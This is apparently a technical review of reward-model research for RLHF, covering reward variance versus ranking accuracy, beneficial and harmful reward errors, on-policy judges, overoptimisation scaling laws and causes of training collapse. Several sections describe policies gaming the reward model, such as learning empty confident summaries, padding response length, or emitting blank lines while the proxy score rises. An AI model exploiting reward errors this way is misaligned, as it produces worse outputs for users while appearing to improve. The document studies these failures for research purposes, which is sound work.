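Accuracy depends only on order, so a reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy slowly, because it gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow. They also construct an almost completely inaccurate reward model that trains the policy quickly. It scores one truly good response much higher than all the others and ranks the others in the wrong order. Its accuracy is at most 2 divided by the number of possible responses, or 0.2% if there are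 a thousand.

These are extreme cases, chosen to show that accuracy alone does not determine how quickly a reward model trains the policy. A more general version of the theorem shows that, at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train the policy quickly and others slowly.

The remaining theorem shows that which reward model works better can depend on the policy being trained. A programming problem might have two excellent solutions, one using a loop and one using recursion. Reward model A gives the recursive solution a high score and everything else the same low score. Reward model B does this for the loop. One policy sometimes writes recursive solutions but almost never loops, and another policy does the opposite. Reward model A separates the first policy's responses but gives nearly all of the second policy's responses the same score, while B is useful only for the second policy.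 Razin and colleagues prove that such pairs of reward models and policies exist even when both policies start with the same true average reward.

The theorems about accuracy and about different policies assume a separate logit for every response, but a real language model uses the same weights for all responses. All three theorems also assume exact gradients, while real training estimates them from a few samples.

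GRPO complicates this because it rescales scores so that small gaps count as much as large ones, which removes the small gradient from the example. The rescaling also enlarges errors, so a trivial difference in wording that moves the score by a hundredth of a point can produce a full-sized update. Razin and colleagues report that the practical implications of their theory also hold for GRPO. In preliminary experiments, they found that multiplying the rewards did not change the trends, perhaps because it amplifies the noise along with the signal.

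### What the experiments add

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a Pythia language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used ArmoRM in place of human judgement, both to label the preference pairs and to score the trained policies. They built five reward models from the same starting model and varied only the share of prompts whose preference pairs were on-policy when training began. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, which contains other models' responses. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale.

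| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% on-policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

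The policy was trained with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. After one pass through the data, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in true reward. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

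The negative correlations do not mean that accuracy is harmful, because they cover only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be perfectly accurate and slow. The five learned reward models also leave some doubt about the cause, since on-policy data raised both the variance and the accuracy on the policy's responses. The squeezed reward model gives cleaner evidence, because it made no ranking errors yet raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did.

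For the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned reward models produced a higher true reward, as measured by ArmoRM, than training on ArmoRM itself. In longer runs, however, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell. With accurate reward models, the policy also changed less, as measured by the KL divergence, to reach a given level of true reward. A developer limited to a short run may therefore want a different reward model from one who plans a long run.

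Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models as policies with each of four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores were 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4. The reward model that produced the highest true reward differed between policies and was not always the most accurate. The one that scored 65.4 had the highest reward variance with every policy and produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned, but the true reward did not rise to match because the reward model was inaccurate. High variance speeds up learning of whatever the reward model scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake.

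Two of the four reward models were built on Gemma, so this experiment crossed model families. It can't show how much harm this did, because the reward models also differed in size and training data.

Low reward variance could explain the puzzling results of Malik and colleagues, because a Llama-based reward model could then pick the best of 16 answers but still give PPO only a weak training signal. A drift towards Llama's style could also explain them, and the published scores don't distinguish between the two explanations. An easy first test would be to measure how much each reward model's scores varied across the Tülu policy's responses.

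### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Reward variance summarises all the scores in one number. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, instead studied reward-model errors on individual responses. They found that the same kind of error can slow training, speed it up or have no effect, depending on how often the policy writes each response.

Suppose a prompt has an excellent response worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.8 and a bad one worth −1. The policy produces them 1%, 30% and 69% of the time, so its average reward r̄ is −0.44. If the responses have nothing in common, each logit changes at the rate π(y)(r(y) − r̄). With correct scores, that rate is 0.01 × 1.44 ≈ 0.014 for the excellent response and 0.30 × 1.24 ≈ 0.37 for the mediocre one, so the mediocre response's logit rises about 26 times as fast. Once the policy produces the mediocre response almost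 every time, its average reward is close to 0.8. The excellent response is then only 0.2 above average and still rare, so progress nearly stops.

If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average becomes −0.98 and only the excellent response is above it. Its logit rises while the other two fall, so the policy moves directly towards the best answer. The error therefore shortens training, and Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the excellent response is rare enough at the start.

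A policy that began by writing the excellent response 30% of the time and the mediocre one 1% of the time would not need the error, because correct scores would raise the excellent response's logit about 35 times as fast as the mediocre one's.

A reward model's error is usually benign if the wrong score is still below the policy's average, because training will make the response less likely anyway. An error is also benign if the policy rarely writes the response. The familiar harmful error is scoring a bad response above the best one, which leads to reward hacking. Shang and colleagues add a less obvious kind, in which a bad response that the policy often writes gets a middling score. The policy can then settle on that response for a long time, even though the reward model scores the best response higher.

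The proof of the beneficial case assumes that the responses are unrelated. In a real language model, training on one response also changes the probability of similar ones. Moving towards the mediocre response may therefore help if it resembles the excellent one, and the trap need not form, but the delay can be even worse if training on one makes the other less likely.

Rewards based on exact checks can also help one model and fail another. Shang and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B prompts with two formatting rules and compared two rewards. One gave half a point for each rule that a response followed, and the other gave a point only if it followed both. When the model already followed one rule much more often than the other, the half points could lead it to learn only the easier rule, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When it followed the two rules about equally often, both rewards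 tended to work. Exceptions included cases where half points worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed. The half-point reward makes no mistakes about which rules a response follows, so a reward's effect can depend on the policy even when its checks are perfect.

### Accuracy on the wrong prompts

If some errors are harmless, a benchmark that counts all errors equally should predict training results poorly. Shang and colleagues trained four language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with 13 reward models each, again using ArmoRM to measure success. Within each language model, the rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produced stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

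This accuracy was measured on prompts from the policy's own training set. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much worse predictor. This is compatible with the strong correlation Malik and colleagues found for best-of-N sampling, because policy training also depends on the gaps between scores, the policy's probabilities, and responses generated only during training.

Shang and colleagues then adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors that are probably benign. A wrongly ordered pair no longer counts against the reward model if the worse response scores below the policy's average for that prompt. Suppose the average is 0.5, the better response scores 0.2 and the worse one 0.3. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but the adjusted measure does not, because training would discourage both responses. The adjusted measure usually predicted the results better, though its correlations also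 stayed below 0.4. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write did not help consistently.

ArmoRM is itself a learned reward model, so a policy that scores well on it may not produce responses that people prefer. The researchers saw similar trends when they used another reward model as the reference and when a GPT model judged the policies' responses, which makes it less likely that ArmoRM's quirks explain the weak correlations.

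### Judges trained on another model's answers

The usefulness of a generative reward model also depends on the policy. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* describes an experiment with generative reward models that reasoned in writing about an answer before scoring it. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and the task was mathematics with answers too complicated for a simple program to check.

The researchers trained three judges from Qwen3-32B using the same method, changing only the source of the answers in the training data. One judge learned from the policy's own answers, another from a weaker Llama model's answers, and the third from the stronger Qwen3-8B's answers. Each became more accurate on held-out answers from its own source.

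Before training, the policy averaged 35.20 on five mathematics competitions. Training it with Qwen3-32B as the judge, prompted but not trained for the task, raised the average to 41.88. With the judge trained on the policy's own answers, it reached 43.41 instead. The judges trained on Llama's and Qwen3-8B's answers produced policies that scored 41.08 and 40.41, well above the starting score but no better than with the untrained judge, so the extra accuracy these judges had gained on other models' answers did not help this policy.

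The margins are small, and much of the difference comes from the 2024 HMMT contest. Without it, the judge trained on the policy's answers led the untrained judge by only about 0.3 points, though it still led the other two trained judges by about 1.3 points. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that off-policy training data can fail to help than that on-policy data gives a large gain.

The same project shows that a reward model can top a benchmark and still do little for a particular policy. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar reward model that ranks first on RewardBench 2, raised the policy's average only from 35.20 to 35.96. The scalar format may not be the main reason, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did no better as a judge that wrote out its reasoning. A judge also doesn't need to come from the policy's model family. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with no training for the task, raised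 the Qwen policy's average to 41.29, close to the result with Qwen3-32B.

### Matching the reward model to the policy

A developer who can only borrow reward models can still choose between them by trying them out. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes using several borrowed reward models of unknown quality to reduce how many human labels RLHF needs. Its practical method compares each reward model's resulting policy with the policy in training, and learns from the one that wins most often. This selects reward models by their results instead of their ranking accuracy.

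The theory behind the method relies on the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues prove that the closer a policy comes to maximising the RLHF objective, the better it must cover the responses that the optimal policy would write. Such a policy is a good source of responses for people to compare. But the guarantee can be very loose, because it contains a factor that grows roughly as e^(2R/β), where R is the largest possible reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is nearly 500 million.

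Malik and colleagues recommend that developers apply a successful reward model's preference data and training settings to their own language model instead of downloading the reward model. The resulting reward model may score lower on a benchmark. With the same combined preference data, their best reward model built on Tülu 3 8B SFT scored 68.2 on RewardBench 2, compared with 72.8 for the one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Even so, reward models built on Tülu were the better choice for training the Tülu policy.

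The preference data should include the policy's own responses. The recipe in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* samples 16 answers to each prompt from the policy, has a stronger model mark them right or wrong, and balances the two groups before training the judge. But training only on the policy's responses can make the reward model less accurate on other text. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, going from no on-policy pairs to half raised the reward variance from 0.314 to 0.555 and accuracy on the policy's responses from 58.7% to 64.0%, with almost no loss of accuracy on UltraFeedback. Going from half to all added only 2 points of accuracy on the policy's responses and lost almost 13 on UltraFeedback. A mixture looks safer, particularly if the policy may later write responses unlike those it started with.

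Matching does not make up for a weak judge. When the researchers at Meta and their collaborators trained Qwen3-1.7B to judge its own answers, its judging accuracy barely improved. The policy trained with this judge averaged 37.79, slightly below the 38.84 achieved when the untrained model was the judge. The 32-billion-parameter judge gained from on-policy data partly because it could already recognise mistakes the smaller policy made.

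On-policy data also go out of date as training proceeds. Some developers retrain the reward model as RLHF improves the policy, and the improved policy can serve as the reward model's new backbone. Each round needs new responses and labels. Developers can use the same responses to measure ranking accuracy and reward variance on the prompts that the next round will use.

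## How reward errors make training unstable

A reward model that is poorly matched to the policy may simply fail to improve it. In other runs, the policy ends up worse than it started or stops writing in sentences. Papers on RLHF call all of these outcomes "unstable", but they have different symptoms and can have different causes.

### Four failures

The word covers at least four things that can go wrong:

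- In overoptimisation, quality falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, so the training curves can look healthy throughout.
- In a collapse, the policy produces blank lines, endless repetition or random characters. Anyone who reads the outputs can see it.
- When progress stalls, the reference reward hardly moves, however long training lasts. Low reward variance can cause this even if the reward model ranks every response correctly.
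- When the outcome depends on the reward model or the random seed, one run succeeds and a nearly identical one fails. Only repeated runs reveal this.

Even a steady training run can make a model worse at some tasks. In the RLHF stage of Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues trained three models for about 800 steps each. The models gained 18 to 20 points on Arena-Hard but lost 12 to 21 points on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether responses follow exact instructions. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss partly to the reward model, which rewarded qualities that can conflict with such instructions. A later training stage with verifiable rewards reversed the loss.

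### The feedback loop

Suppose that 1% of a policy's responses end with a confident but empty summary. The reward model scores these responses a quarter of a point higher than the rest, although they are a quarter of a point worse. Because they tend to score above average, each update makes them more likely, and the next batch contains slightly more of them to reinforce. If each update multiplies their odds by 1.5, their share grows from 1% to 7% after five updates, 37% after ten and 82% after fifteen. By then the average score has risen by 0.2 points and the average quality has fallen by the same amount.

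The policy has also moved away from the reward model's training data. Empty summaries were rare in the preference pairs, so the pairs did little to teach the reward model how to score them. Once most responses contain an empty summary, the policy starts to produce variants that were not in the pairs, such as two summaries in a row. If the reward model overrates some of these variants, training makes them more common too. The reward model doesn't change, but its average error grows because the policy writes more of the text that the reward model scores incorrectly.

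When the reward model underrates text, the policy learns to avoid that text, so these errors do not feed the loop. Wang and colleagues benefited from such an error. When a policy reached its length limit before it finished reasoning, they sent the whole unfinished text to the reward model. The reward model usually gave it a low score, which they attribute to the lack of such text in its training data, and the low scores discouraged rambling.

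### Overoptimisation curves

If most of what a reward model rewards is good, quality should rise at first and then fall as a policy is optimised against it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label the preferred response in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each small model and used the large one to measure the quality of the policy's responses.

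They measured the policy's movement as d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting point. With PPO, the gain in reference reward followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, and β is not the weight of the KL penalty. A larger α means faster improvement, and a larger β means the improvement wears off sooner.

The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is always about 2.7 times as far. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 near d = 2.7 and is zero near d = 7.4. The KL divergence is d², so these points correspond to about 7.4 and 55 nats. Reducing β to 0.4 moves the peak to d = 4.5 and raises the gain there to 1.79. Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

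A slightly different formula, d(α − βd), fits best-of-N sampling. It was chosen from results with N up to 1,000 and then predicted results with N up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, but with PPO, α was almost the same across model sizes, so the main advantage of larger models was a later and gentler decline. More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference.

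Random errors in the scores would not normally cause a decline. Suppose a score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, and both have normal distributions. Each extra point of score then brings, on average,

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

extra points of quality. If quality varies three times as much as the noise, this is 0.75. Selecting high-scoring responses gives a smaller improvement than the scores suggest, but it never makes quality worse. Gao and colleagues therefore expect that most of the decline comes from texts unlike the training data, where high scores stop indicating quality. This fits the feedback loop, but they did not test it directly, and noise with another distribution could also cause a decline.

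"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that a KL penalty affected quality in the same way as stopping training early. At a given divergence from the initial policy, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the reference reward. According to the paper, this result may depend heavily on other settings. Policy size mattered less than the researchers had expected. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best quality at almost the same divergence, though the larger one gained less.

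The formula also suggests how much a developer could gain by retraining the reward model on fresh responses. If α and β stay the same in each round and the distances d add up, two rounds, each stopped at its peak, would give twice the gain of one round at twice the distance. Gao and colleagues derived the general version of this result but did not run the experiment.

### What later work changed

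The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the PPO formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the reference. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the formula's logarithm may not be essential. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. DPO has an implicit scalar reward, so these results do not rule out scalar rewards as a cause.

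Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of each possible response comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses are relevant to any given prompt. If the developer has M comparisons and lets the policy diverge by at most K nats, the average gain in quality is at most

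σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The divergence limit K stops the policy from concentrating on a few excellent responses. The number of comparisons also matters, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The best of that many draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is only about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above average.

With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the data cover at most 2,000 relevant responses. This sets a limit of log 2,001, or about 7.6 nats, and a divergence above that limit cannot raise the maximum gain. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit to 9.9 nats but would increase the maximum gain by only 14%.

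To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain. They also prove that, with well-chosen comparisons, the gain can come within a constant factor of the upper limit. But their experiments used best-of-N sampling and a method that reweights the starting policy's responses, so no policy moved step by step into unfamiliar text. The theory also does not predict how far quality falls when a policy keeps exploiting errors.

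### Two projects that met collapse

Wang and colleagues at Nvidia attributed the collapses they saw with unfamiliar prompts to misleading scores, but they give no figures for runs with and without such prompts. Their evidence on reward model size is more detailed. They built reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters from Qwen2.5 chat models, then used each to train the same policy with the same recipe.

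The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its score mainly by writing longer responses. Response length was much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model, and that policy did best on Arena-Hard after a correction for style and scored about 3% higher on a mathematics competition. The two reward models' RewardBench scores differed only modestly, at 92.0 and 95.2, but the resulting policies behaved very differently.

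The smaller reward model could still support a longer run with different settings. All three runs in the table used the same KL penalty, and each score comes from that run's best checkpoint before collapse.

| Settings with the 7-billion-parameter reward model | Training step | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, corrected for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averaged over all tokens in the batch | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
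| Loss averaged within each response first | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| Loss averaged within each response first, and bounded rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

Averaging over all tokens gives a 1,000-token response ten times the influence of a 100-token one. Averaging within each response first gives them equal influence, and this limited the growth in length. To bound the rewards, Wang and colleagues standardised the scores in each group and applied the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. A response one standard deviation above the group mean gets 0.76, and one 2.5 standard deviations above gets 0.99. Bounding the rewards added 400 steps to the run, but the score corrected for style fell slightly, so the extra training may have improved style more than substance.

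With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without any of these measures. The policy scored 91.0 on Arena-Hard without them and 90.0 with them. But these runs used a stronger policy, so the reward model may not be the only reason for their stability.

In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025), Harðarson, Loftsson and Ólafsson trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to summarise rulings of Iceland's supreme court. In their first PPO runs, the policy soon wrote blank lines, random characters and fragments of words, while its rewards and KL divergence rose sharply. They then normalised the reward scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at the start of training. Training became much more stable, but slow.

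Shifting and rescaling the scores changes how strongly they affect the policy, but not which of two responses scores higher. If a page of blank lines outscored a real summary before normalisation, it still did afterwards. Under the standard RLHF objective, dividing all scores by 5 has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying the KL penalty by 5. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, a one-point lead in the original scores would then multiply a response's odds against its rival by about 7 instead of 22,000. The reward model's errors may therefore have remained, while the policy no longer moved far enough to exploit them.

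Harðarson and colleagues kept training from collapsing, but it brought no clear improvement. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with human summaries, fell from 0.283 to 0.269. A lawyer who ranked summaries of 25 rulings put the RLHF model first, with an average rank of 2.20 against 2.36 for the same model before RLHF, but gave it slightly lower marks for language and legal accuracy. On five of the rulings, two other experts ranked the earlier model higher. The model with the highest ROUGE score, trained with DPO, came last in the lawyer's ranking, so ROUGE was a poor guide to quality.

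### What generalisation bounds prove

Two theoretical papers from 2026 prove limits on how badly RLHF can generalise. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, start from the value of the RLHF objective that a developer can measure, using a learned reward and a limited sample. They compare it with the value under the true reward over all prompts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most the sum of three terms:

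- sampling error, (1 + 2βτ)(√(log(4/δ)/2n) + √(log(4/δ)/2nm)), for n prompts with m responses each;
- reward shift, C√L, where L is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution and C measures how far the policy has moved from that distribution;
- KL clipping error, which is β times the average amount that clipping removes from the log ratios used to estimate the KL penalty.

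Clipping keeps each log ratio between −τ and τ, so that a few extreme responses do not dominate the estimate. A smaller τ reduces the sampling error but increases the clipping error. Sampling more responses to the same prompts reduces only part of the sampling error, because it does not make the sample of prompts more representative.

The reward-shift term describes the feedback loop. C is the root mean square, over the training distribution, of the ratio between how often the policy writes a text and how often the text occurs in that distribution. If the policy's distribution is the same as the training distribution, C is 1.

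In the earlier example, the reward model overrated empty summaries by half a point. If they make up 1% of its training distribution and the model scores everything else correctly, √L is 0.05. When they also make up 1% of the policy's responses, the average error is 0.005 and the reward-shift limit is 0.05. When they make up half of the responses, C is about 5, so the limit rises to about 0.25, which almost exactly matches the average error of 0.25.

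Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of two factors, one for unfamiliar prompts and one for unfamiliar responses. Wang and colleagues limited the first factor by taking their RLHF prompts from the reward model's training data, but the second can still grow as the policy changes.

The bound requires rewards between 0 and 1, and a policy that writes only texts that could occur in the training distribution. It can also be very loose, because C is at least e^(KL/2), where KL is the policy's divergence from the training distribution. At 7.4 nats, the peak in the example from Gao and colleagues, C is at least 40. The reward-shift term then exceeds 1, the largest possible error, unless √L is below 0.025. The bound applies to a finished policy, so it cannot predict when a training run will collapse.

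*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) excludes reward-model error by assuming that training uses the true rewards. It also assumes that each reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and that the training prompts cover almost all the relevant features. Under these conditions, the gap between the trained policy and the best possible one shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts, so four times as many prompts would roughly halve the gap.

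In this theory, extra gradient steps reduce the limit on the gap, whereas in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, extra training eventually made the policy worse. The contrast fits the view that overoptimisation comes from errors in the reward, not from long training itself. But Li and colleagues tested their results only in small simulations, and a language model may not satisfy their assumptions.

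### Other causes of instability

Wang and colleagues extended training from 350 steps to 950 without changing the reward model, so its errors alone did not determine when training collapsed. Several other parts of the procedure can make training unstable.

Training may become unstable partly because every token in a response gets the same credit. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that this makes updates noisy and gives long responses too much influence. Their method divides the score among the sentences, then among the tokens in each sentence, keeping the total the same. To estimate how much a sentence contributes, they delete one word at a time and measure the change in the score.

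They used the same reward model to train Gemma 2 9B with each of four ways of assigning credit. The table shows how jerky training was, measured by the average change in the PPO objective between consecutive checkpoints, and how far the policy had drifted late in training.

| Credit assignment | Change in objective, steps 0–1,000 | Change in objective, steps 5,000–6,000 | KL divergence, steps 5,000–6,000 |
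|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every token | 0.0113 | 0.0111 | 0.0052 |
| Divided among sentences | 0.0013 | 0.0087 | 0.0062 |
| Adjusted for each token only | 0.0062 | 0.0095 | 0.0090 |
| Divided among sentences, then tokens | 0.0010 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 |

The combined method looks much smoother early on, but the results come from three seeds and the reported spreads are larger than the differences. The advantage also shrank later. Adjusting credit only at the token level produced the most drift, so finer credit was not always safer. This version drifted fastest at higher learning rates, while ordinary RLHF stayed comparatively close to its starting point. GPT-4o-mini rated the combined method's responses better than those of ordinary RLHF in 53% of comparisons and worse in 36.5%, with the rest tied.

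Shared credit can make training slow or erratic, but it does not explain why quality would fall while the score rises, because a policy gradient with shared credit still points towards higher scores when averaged over enough samples. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that dividing a score more finely cannot correct a reward model that scores bad responses highly.

Differences in score scales between tasks may also make training unstable. If scores for stories vary by ten points and scores for code vary by one, the stories can produce updates ten times as large. GRPO avoids this by standardising the scores for each prompt separately, but the problem can return when a developer adds two rewards together. For one training stage, Wang and colleagues gave a response 0 if it broke an instruction, and otherwise 1 plus a number between 0 and 1 based on the reward model's score. Even an extreme score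 could not lift a failing response above a passing one. They designed this reward to preserve response quality, so their result does not show how often unequal scales cause training to collapse.

Errors in the value function, the extra network that predicts the reward, can also affect PPO. Suppose responses to a prompt average 4 points and one of them scores 3. Its advantage should be −1, but if the network predicts 0, the advantage is +3 and the update makes a below-average response more likely. Better responses get larger advantages, so the error can cancel out over many samples, but it adds noise in small batches. Wang and colleagues used GRPO, which has no value function, so this kind of error cannot explain the collapses they observed.

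Training settings can cause instability even without a learned reward. Wang and colleagues trained a policy to write code, using rewards that came from running the programs. A higher sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, improved accuracy but could lead to an "entropy explosion", in which the policy's choices become increasingly random. Chen and colleagues, who did use a reward model, found that some methods that assign credit to individual tokens collapsed at high learning rates.

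### Experiments that can separate the causes

When a policy exploits errors in the reward model, the proxy reward rises while the quality of the text falls, whereas a learning rate that is too high is likely to lower both. In the first Icelandic runs, the rewards rose as the text disintegrated, which fits exploitation. Normalising the scores then made a difference, so their scale probably determined how quickly the policy reached those errors.

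A firmer answer requires changing one part of the procedure at a time.

| Suspected cause | Change only this | Result that would support the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the reward model | Train on the reference reward instead | The decline or collapse disappears |
| Unfamiliar prompts | Take prompts from inside or outside the preference data | Only runs with outside prompts fail |
| Shared credit | Divide the same total score among sentences or tokens | Training becomes steadier |
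| Scale of the scores | Multiply all scores by a constant | Stability changes although the rankings do not |
| Value-function error | Replace the value network with group averages | Training becomes steadier |
| Optimiser settings | Vary the learning rate or sampling temperature | The failure appears or disappears with the same reward |

Razin and colleagues came close to running the test in the first row when they compared ArmoRM, their reference reward, with reward models trained on its labels. The decline in some long runs with the learned reward models is good evidence that reward errors cause overoptimisation. It is weaker evidence about sudden collapse, which their experiment was not designed to study.

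Experiments that change one part at a time can miss causes that act together. An inaccurate reward model and aggressive training settings, such as a high learning rate or a long run, might each be harmless alone but destabilise training together. To test this, researchers would have to train the same policy with an accurate and an inaccurate reward model, each under both cautious and aggressive settings. Wang and colleagues tried different settings with a small reward model and a large one, but they used a different policy with each.

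Each combination also needs to be run with several seeds. In the experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, 29% of the ordinary PPO runs left the policy worse than it started, so a single run could have suggested either that PPO harms the policy or that it doesn't.

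## Scalar reward models that generalise better

Researchers have tried to make reward models generalise better while keeping their output a single number. They have changed how the number is computed, added tasks and penalties to the training, and cleaned up the preference pairs used for it. Some of these changes raised accuracy on unfamiliar text by more than ten points, which suggests that the single number is not the main reason reward models fail on such text.

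### Two ways to compute one number

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two kinds of scalar reward. An explicit reward model applies a linear layer u to the hidden state h at the end of the response:

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y).

An implicit reward model is the kind that DPO produces, with the score

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

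Both kinds can start from the same backbone and learn from the same preference pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss. They still generalise differently, and one-word answers show why. Suppose people prefer "yes" to "no" as the answer to a prompt x, and training adjusts only the final layer and leaves the hidden states fixed. In the explicit model, the update adds a multiple of h(x, yes) − h(x, no) to u. The score of any other answer y′ to a prompt x′ then changes in proportion to

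h(x′, y′) · (h(x, yes) − h(x, no)).

If training raises the score of "yes" and the backbone gives "sure" a similar hidden state, the score of "sure" rises too, even if "sure" never occurs in the training data.

The output layer of a language model instead has separate weights w for every token. The log-probability of a token is w · h(x) minus a term that is the same for all tokens, so the gap between the implicit rewards of tokens a and b is

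β(w_a − w_b) · h(x), minus the value of this expression before training.

Training on "yes" and "no" changes only the weights for those two tokens. The reward gap between "sure" and "nope" starts at zero and stays there, so the model ranks them no better than chance. Its ranking of longer answers can be even worse. Words that could fill the same place in a sentence compete for probability, so training that makes one more likely can lower the reward of its synonyms.

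In a simple experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four replies that agreed with a statement to four that disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still always right, while the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. The training also adjusted the hidden states, so the implicit models' weakness does not depend on keeping them fixed.

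The researchers then used six backbones with 1 to 8 billion parameters and more realistic data. The table shows average ranking accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
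| Mathematics | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models generalised better to new wording, though their scores still fell by almost nine points under paraphrasing and translation. The 98.8% figure may be partly due to format, because the correct solutions in RewardBench's mathematics pairs all have boxed answers. Explicit models had no advantage on new subjects, and after training on chat they scored ten points lower than implicit models on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for that reversal.

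They did test another explanation, that implicit models are weak because raising the reward of a correct answer also means learning to write it. The test used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are much easier to check than to find. After training, an implicit model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an explicit model, but it could not produce any correct routes.

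This is possible because the implicit reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed, not on how high it is. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 requires the probability of a correct answer to grow by a factor of at most 22,000, so an answer that began at one in a trillion would still be at only about one in 45 million.

The results on new wording count against a simple version of the information-loss argument. An explicit model reduces the whole response to one hidden state and then to one number, while an implicit reward uses the probability of every token. If losing detail made scores unreliable, the implicit reward should have coped better with paraphrases. Losing detail can help when the detail is wording that doesn't affect quality. However, the results on mathematics and code show that using token-level detail is not always a disadvantage.

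### Protecting and enriching the hidden states

An explicit reward model can treat a paraphrase like the original only if the backbone gives both texts similar hidden states. Reward training can damage this structure because the new scoring layer starts with random weights, and the early gradients passing through it also change the backbone.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tried to limit the damage by keeping the language model's original output layer beside the scoring layer. Both layers use the same hidden states, and training minimises

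(1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss.

In the simplest version, the second term encourages the model to give the preferred response a high probability. The hidden states must therefore remain useful for writing text as well as for scoring it. After training, the reward model uses only the scoring layer.

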